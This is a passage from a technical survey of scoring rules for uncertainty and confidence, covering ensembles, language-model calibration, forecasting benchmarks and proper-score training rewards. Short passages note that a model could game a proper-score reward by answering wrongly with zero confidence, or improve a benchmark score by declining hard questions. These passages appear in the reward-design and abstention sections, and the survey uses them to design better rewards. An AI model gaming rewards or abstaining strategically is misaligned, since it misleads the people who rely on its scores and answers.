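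The benchmark generates its own data, so the true probability of each set of labels is known. Subtracting the true distribution's log loss from the method's leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Generated data also provide a standard that real data lack, because exact Bayesian inference with the known generating process would give the best possible predictions. That inference requires too much computation, so the benchmark compares methods that approximate it.

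The table shows the average results.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Excess log loss, one label | Excess log loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
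| Stochastic Langevin MCMC | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods scored nearly the same on single labels, but when scored on ten labels jointly, three of them did much better than the single network, while deep ensembles and dropout did not. The ensemble with prior functions adds a fixed random function to each network, which keeps the networks from agreeing where they have little data. Adding these functions reduced the ensemble's joint loss by about a quarter and left its single-label loss unchanged. The best method, which draws many sets of network parameters by a random search, needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

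Osband and colleagues then tested whether joint predictions matter for decisions. In each test, a program repeatedly chose among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards and learned from the results. It used Thompson sampling, which draws one possible model from the current belief and takes the best action under that model. Over 50,000 steps, methods with better joint predictions lost less reward. The loss on single labels did not correlate significantly with the reward lost. The comparison covers only six methods because Osband and colleagues left out the Langevin method, which required too much computation.

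The joint results stayed similar when Osband and colleagues changed the hidden network's width or activation function, but the results on single labels sometimes reversed. However, they chose each method's settings using a combination of both losses, so tuning for single labels alone might separate the methods differently. The evidence also comes entirely from synthetic data, and the hidden network had much the same architecture as the networks trained on its labels.

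Later papers used the same testbed. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) adds a small network, the epinet, to an ordinary one, and reports better joint predictions with less computation. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) again found that methods with similar scores on single labels differed in their joint predictions, and that this difference was closely related to how well they made decisions.

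Joint scoring is harder to use on ordinary image benchmarks. A model's uncertainties about two random photographs, say of a ship and a cat, may have little in common, so its joint prediction for the two labels is close to the product of its separate predictions. Uncertainty about one label affects the prediction for another only when the test inputs are related.

### Uncertainty measures built from proper scores

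*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, by Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, uses scoring rules to measure the uncertainty in a second-order distribution rather than grading it against outcomes. The method scores the average forecast as if each network's forecast in turn were the true distribution. The expected loss is the sum of an entropy term, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, and a divergence term, which measures epistemic uncertainty.

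In the table, q_k is one network's probability for class k, q̄_k is the average over the networks, and the sums run over the classes.

| Score | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −Σ q̄_k log q̄_k | average of −Σ q_k log q_k | average of Σ q_k log(q_k/q̄_k) |
| Brier score | 1 − Σ q̄_k² | average of 1 − Σ q_k² | average of Σ (q_k − q̄_k)² |
| Error rate | 1 − max q̄_k | average of 1 − max q_k | total minus aleatoric |

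The log loss version is the common formula that gave strongly correlated aleatoric and epistemic estimates on ImageNet. The next table shows the results of all three versions for the two ensembles and for a third ensemble, whose networks agree on which side is likelier but assign it different probabilities. Each entry gives the aleatoric part plus the epistemic part.

| Networks' probabilities of heads | Log loss | Brier score | Error rate |
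|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.693 + 0 | 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 + 0 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0 + 0.693 | 0 + 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 |
| Half 0.6, half 0.9 | 0.499 + 0.063 | 0.33 + 0.045 | 0.25 + 0 |

The error-rate version assigns the last ensemble zero epistemic uncertainty, because learning the true probability would not change the predicted side. All three versions measure how much the networks disagree, but not whether the disagreement is justified.

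Hofman and colleagues argue that the right uncertainty measure depends on the task. In selective prediction, the score should match the user's loss, and total uncertainty is the best criterion because it estimates the expected loss on each case. Researchers often use rejection curves to judge epistemic measures too, but Hofman and colleagues consider this questionable because those measures are not designed for selective prediction.

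The out-of-distribution detection experiment used an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and compared CIFAR-10 test images with those from three other data sets. The table shows the AUROC of each epistemic measure for ensembles, averaged over three runs.

| Unfamiliar data | Log loss | Brier score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
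| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The log loss measure also did best with dropout and the Laplace approximation. Its lead over the Brier measure was small, at most 0.013 in any of the nine comparisons.

The order changed in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which examples people should label next. On handwritten digits, clothing and several sets of medical images, classification errors fell fastest when the model chose examples using the error-rate measure. Hofman and colleagues suggest that a new label is most useful when the networks disagree about the most likely class, which is the only disagreement this measure counts. A benchmark that used only out-of-distribution detection would have ranked this measure last.

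An earlier paper by Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), also covers credal sets, which list the plausible distributions without assigning them probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to numerical predictions, with measures based on log loss, CRPS and squared error.

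For numerical predictions, the choice of score can change whether epistemic uncertainty appears to rise or fall. Suppose two networks predict mean temperatures of 19°C and 21°C, both with a standard deviation of 1°C. One of Fishkov and colleagues' formulas, which compares every pair of networks, gives an epistemic part of 1 under log loss and 2 under squared error. If both standard deviations rise to 2°C, the epistemic part falls to 0.25 under log loss but stays at 2 under squared error. The results differ because log loss measures the disagreement relative to the predicted noise, while squared error measures it in squared degrees.

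### When every network is wrong

Networks can also agree because they make the same mistake. If the true boundary between two classes is curved, an ensemble of linear classifiers trained on enough data will learn nearly the same straight line. The measures above will then show almost no epistemic uncertainty, even where the forecasts are badly wrong and a more flexible model could correct them.

Researchers were still debating these limits in 2026. In February, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman published a position paper calling methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty fundamentally incomplete. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), which cites that paper, is about the calibration of epistemic uncertainty in second-order classifiers.

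## Scoring the confidence of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities form a predictive distribution, so log loss and the Brier score apply to them directly. But someone who asks a question wants to know whether the answer is right, and next-token probabilities don't measure that.

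### Why token probabilities are not enough

Suppose that, when asked for the capital of Australia, a model replies "Canberra" with probability 0.4, "It's Canberra" with 0.3, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.2 and "Sydney" with 0.1. Its most likely reply has a probability of only 0.4, but 90% of its replies name Canberra. Long replies have even lower probabilities, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

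The probabilities of the different wordings add up to 0.9, but this is the probability that the model will name Canberra, not the probability that Canberra is the capital. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time.

Token probabilities can overstate confidence when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured such a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its final answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the model was right 63% of the time, but this confidence had an ECE of 0.36, which suggests that it averaged about 0.99. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the tokens that repeat that answer have probabilities close to 1. The confidence values still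 helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of the seven methods tested.

### Four measures and what they predict

| Measure | Event it predicts | Suitable proper score |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Which token comes next in a given text | Log loss, often reported as perplexity |
| Option probabilities | Which option in a multiple-choice question is right | Multi-class log loss or Brier score |
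| Stated confidence | Whether the model's answer is right | Log loss or Brier score for correctness |
| Agreement among sampled answers | Whether the model will give the same answer again | Log loss or Brier score for correctness, if used as a confidence |

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean log loss per token. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens of a text, the mean log loss is 0.768 and the perplexity is 2.15. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity can't be used to compare models that divide text into different tokens, but total log loss per character can. A low perplexity doesn't show that a model is truthful, because a model scores well on text that repeats a popular error by predicting the error.

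For multiple-choice questions, researchers can take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. They can then score these probabilities against the correct label, as they would for an image classifier with four classes. This requires access to token probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

Stated confidence is a number, such as 80%, that a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. It works with any model, but the numbers need not be consistent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, the confidences in contradictory answers added up to more than 1 on unfamiliar data sets. They also describe a related method by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who asked the model whether an answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as the confidence.

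To measure agreement, researchers ask a model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. If six of ten answers name Canberra, the agreement is 0.6. Scoring the agreement against whether the answer is correct shows how well it works as a confidence, although log loss is infinite if all ten samples give the same wrong answer. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) proposed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers are spread over different meanings. Entropy is not a probability, so researchers must use labelled examples to convert it to one before they can apply a proper score. They can compute AUROC directly from the entropies because it depends only on their order.

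### Scoring a free-form answer

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence, and an automatic grader compares the answer with a reference. Correctness scoring then compares the confidence with the grade. The table shows the Brier score and log loss for five answers.

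| Grade | Stated confidence | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| Right | 60% | 0.16 | 0.511 |
| Wrong | 70% | 0.49 | 1.204 |
| Right | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 100% | 1 | infinite |

The mean Brier score is 0.332. The mean log loss is infinite because of the last answer, but it is 1.75 with a probability floor of 0.001 and 1.29 with a floor of 0.01. Infinite log loss is a common problem because language models often state round numbers. If a model states whole percentages, 100% could mean anything from 99.5% upwards, and a floor of 0.005 would match that precision. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts about real events, uses a floor of 0.001.

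Like wrong labels in an image data set, grading errors affect log loss more than the Brier score. Even if a model is always right, a grader might reject 5% of its answers because their wording differs from the reference.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.0499 | 0.346 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |

Both scores are better at 95% confidence, which matches the share of answers that the grader accepts, but the difference is much larger under log loss. Researchers who report log loss should therefore manually check the high-confidence answers that the grader rejected.

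Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact text match, which can cause grading errors. For several other data sets, a second language model judged the answers, and for mathematics a program compared the expressions. The program made enough errors to destabilize training, so for mathematics they trained only on problems with numerical answers.

### Counting abstentions

If a benchmark leaves out the questions that a model declines to answer, the model can improve its score by declining the hard ones. For example, a model might have a mean Brier score of 0.05 on 60 easy questions and 0.24 on 40 hard ones, or 0.126 overall. If it declines the hard ones, its score improves to 0.05. Leaving out declined questions is fair only if the benchmark compares all models on the same questions, and readers also need to know how many questions each model declined.

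ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, avoid exclusion for this reason. Their questions have four options, and they replace each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence. This has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. But an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.25, so a model would do better by refusing. The same is true for any chance between 25% and 75%. Counting a refusal as a wrong answer with 0% confidence would be worse still, because it would earn a perfect Brier score.

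The problem comes from correctness scoring, which does not reward right answers as such. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests forecasts of real events, uses a score that does. Higher is better, and a model that gives one answer with confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. Abstaining scores 0. An honest model whose answer has a probability p of being right expects to score p², so it never gains by abstaining. (ECUAS similarly adds a penalty for errors.)

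A FutureSim forecast can also assign probabilities to several outcomes. In FutureSim's Super Bowl example, the forecast gives the Seattle Seahawks 0.55, the Chiefs 0.25 and the 49ers 0.10, and the Seahawks win. The score is 1 − (1 − 0.55)² − 0.25² − 0.10², or 0.725.

Models should abstain more often when wrong answers carry a heavy penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised this penalty and found that models failed to abstain accordingly, although their stated confidence and its Brier score stayed stable. A good Brier score therefore doesn't show that a model will act on its confidence. A developer could instead write code that withholds answers whose stated confidence falls below a threshold based on the penalty for errors.

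### What benchmarks of stated confidence report

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three times on 200 private questions. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known texts, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367.

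The paper concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak, because Gemini's Brier score equals Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, and the Brier score measures more than calibration. The paper also notes that five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for calibrated random guessing. But a calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% would score 0.24, which is also worse. Only an expected score above 0.25 proves miscalibration, and Flash-Lite's score is well above that.

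*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) splits the score into calibration error and resolution, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It compares models' stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that estimates correctness from a model's internal activations. The probe had almost no calibration error and higher resolution than stated confidence, which was overconfident. The models' activations therefore contained information about correctness that was missing from their stated confidence.

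*CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) lists only ECE, AUROC and a rank correlation as measures, even though one of its methods trains a model with the Brier score. Readers cannot work out a proper score from ECE and AUROC. In the earlier example, Method B gave confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 to two halves of its answers, which were right 100% and 60% of the time. If it had given 0.8 and 0.6 instead, its accuracy, ECE and AUROC would be the same, but its Brier score would rise from 0.13 to 0.14 and its log loss from 0.400 to 0.448.

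### Forecasting real events

When a question asks for the probability of a future event that it defines, the model cannot improve its score by choosing a different answer, as it can with free-form answers, and nobody has to judge an answer's wording. If the event happens after the model's training ends, the model also cannot have memorised the outcome.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that regularly adds new questions and scores yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score. Some questions come from prediction platforms like Polymarket, and a program generates others from data such as share prices. Forecasters answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts scores for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula, which subtracts the question's estimated difficulty from each Brier score and adds the average difficulty.

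Since March 2026, the main ForecastBench measure has been the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score)).

Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. Kučinskas and colleagues claimed that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after readers objected. With one question, the square root turns the Brier score into absolute error, which rewards forecasts of 0 or 1. With ten independent questions, the best forecast is already close to what the forecaster believes. The benchmark takes the square root only after averaging, so the index ranks models exactly as the mean Brier score does.

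In March, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, led with an index of 70.6, against 67.9 for the best AI systems. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave the top system, from Cassi AI, a p-value of 0.41, which neither rules out equal accuracy nor proves it. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast.

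The institute, which runs ForecastBench, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human record. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

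The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) offers a more direct comparison. In February, it launched FutureEval to compare AI systems with people, using what Metaculus calls probabilistic scoring. Its best human forecasters were still ahead at that time. In September, an AI system won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One tournament is limited evidence, but the people and AI systems in it competed at the same time.

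Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked models to answer 287 yes-or-no questions as if it were 1 July 2026. The researchers already knew the outcomes, but the models could search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra had a Brier Index of 58.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 57.5, equivalent to Brier scores of 0.173 and 0.181. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were further apart, at 0.058 and 0.110. With 287 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of about 0.06, so Astra's value may be entirely due to chance. Astra declined to answer some political questions, and Wang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered, so the small difference in Brier scores may partly reflect different questions.

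On the 54 questions that matched Polymarket contracts, six of the eight models that searched for information came within 2.7 index points of the market price. Without searching, every model did worse than the market.

Other benchmarks allow more than two outcomes. Forecast-Dojo sets any negative probabilities in a usable forecast to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and then applies the multi-class Brier score. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) scores forecasts of events in a simulated world, using the Brier score for yes-or-no questions and a normalised CRPS for numerical ones. Some models rank well on the yes-or-no questions but lower on the numerical ones.

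### Proper scores as training rewards

Developers can also use these scores to train language models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to the same question, each response receives a reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper rewards. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events for training and 965 for testing. The model made eight forecasts per question, and training favoured those whose reward was above the average of the eight.

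Rewards based on log loss and the Brier score have the same optimal forecast, but they weight improvements differently. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.2 beats one of 0.02 by 2.30 under log loss, while a forecast of 0.68 beats one of 0.5 by only 0.31. Under the Brier score, the gaps are 0.32 and 0.15. Training on log loss therefore puts much more relative weight on correcting the very low forecast. Turtel and colleagues clipped all probabilities at 0.001 and 0.999, which limits this effect, and penalized unreadable outputs at least as heavily as the worst valid forecast.

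The table shows the results with one training seed per reward. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 0.5.

| Training reward | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log loss | 0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
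| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score. The model trained on the Brier score did best, but only by 0.0005. For comparison, always forecasting the test set's event rate of 28.5% would score 0.204.

That lead disappeared when Turtel and colleagues trained three models with the log loss reward and three with the Brier reward. The mean Brier score was 0.1651 for the log-trained models and 0.1662 for the Brier-trained ones, and the ranges overlapped. The mean AUC was the same. On log loss, however, all three log-trained models beat all three Brier-trained ones, though the closest pair differed by only 0.0011.

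Dividing the Brier score into bias, information and noise revealed a larger difference. Bias is how far forecasts are too high or too low overall, information is how much they vary with the outcomes, and noise is how much they vary for unrelated reasons. Across the three seeds, better information improved the Brier-trained models' score by 2.5%, but more noise worsened it by 2.3% and more bias by 1.2%. The estimated probability that these models had both more information and more noise was very high, but the estimate depends on a statistical model of the forecasts and on only three training runs per reward.

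Taking the median of several forecasts reduces noise, so it should help the Brier-trained model more. In the single-seed experiment, using the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's Brier score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's Brier score from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

When the model chooses its own answer, a proper score alone is an unsafe reward. Damani and colleagues point out that a model could deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence and get a perfect score. They therefore add a point for a correct answer. With confidence q, and z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

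z − (q − z)².

For a single answer, this is the same as FutureSim's score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting confidence q = p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The table compares this reward with three alternatives when the model reports p honestly.

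| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier score only | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.188 | 0.063 | −0.312 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.193 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.188 | 0.563 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Rewarding correctness alone favours good answers but ignores confidence. If log loss is added, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores better than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness cannot fully fix this, because log loss has no upper limit. But if probabilities are clipped at 0.001 and 0.999, a correctness reward of about 6.9 would be enough. Turtel and colleagues did not need a correctness term, because their questions fixed the event in advance.

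Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. After training on HotpotQA, it was about as accurate as a model trained on correctness alone (62.1% against 63.0%), but its Brier score was 0.21 instead of 0.37 and its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37. Most of this improvement was in calibration, since always stating a confidence of 62.1% would already give a Brier score of 0.235. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so the reward accounts for most of the gain.

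On six other data sets, the combined reward lowered the average ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, still a large error. In mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict whether answers were correct matched the combined reward's ECE of 0.10 and had a better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.17. The classifier requires running a second large model, while with the combined reward one model gives both the answer and the confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.
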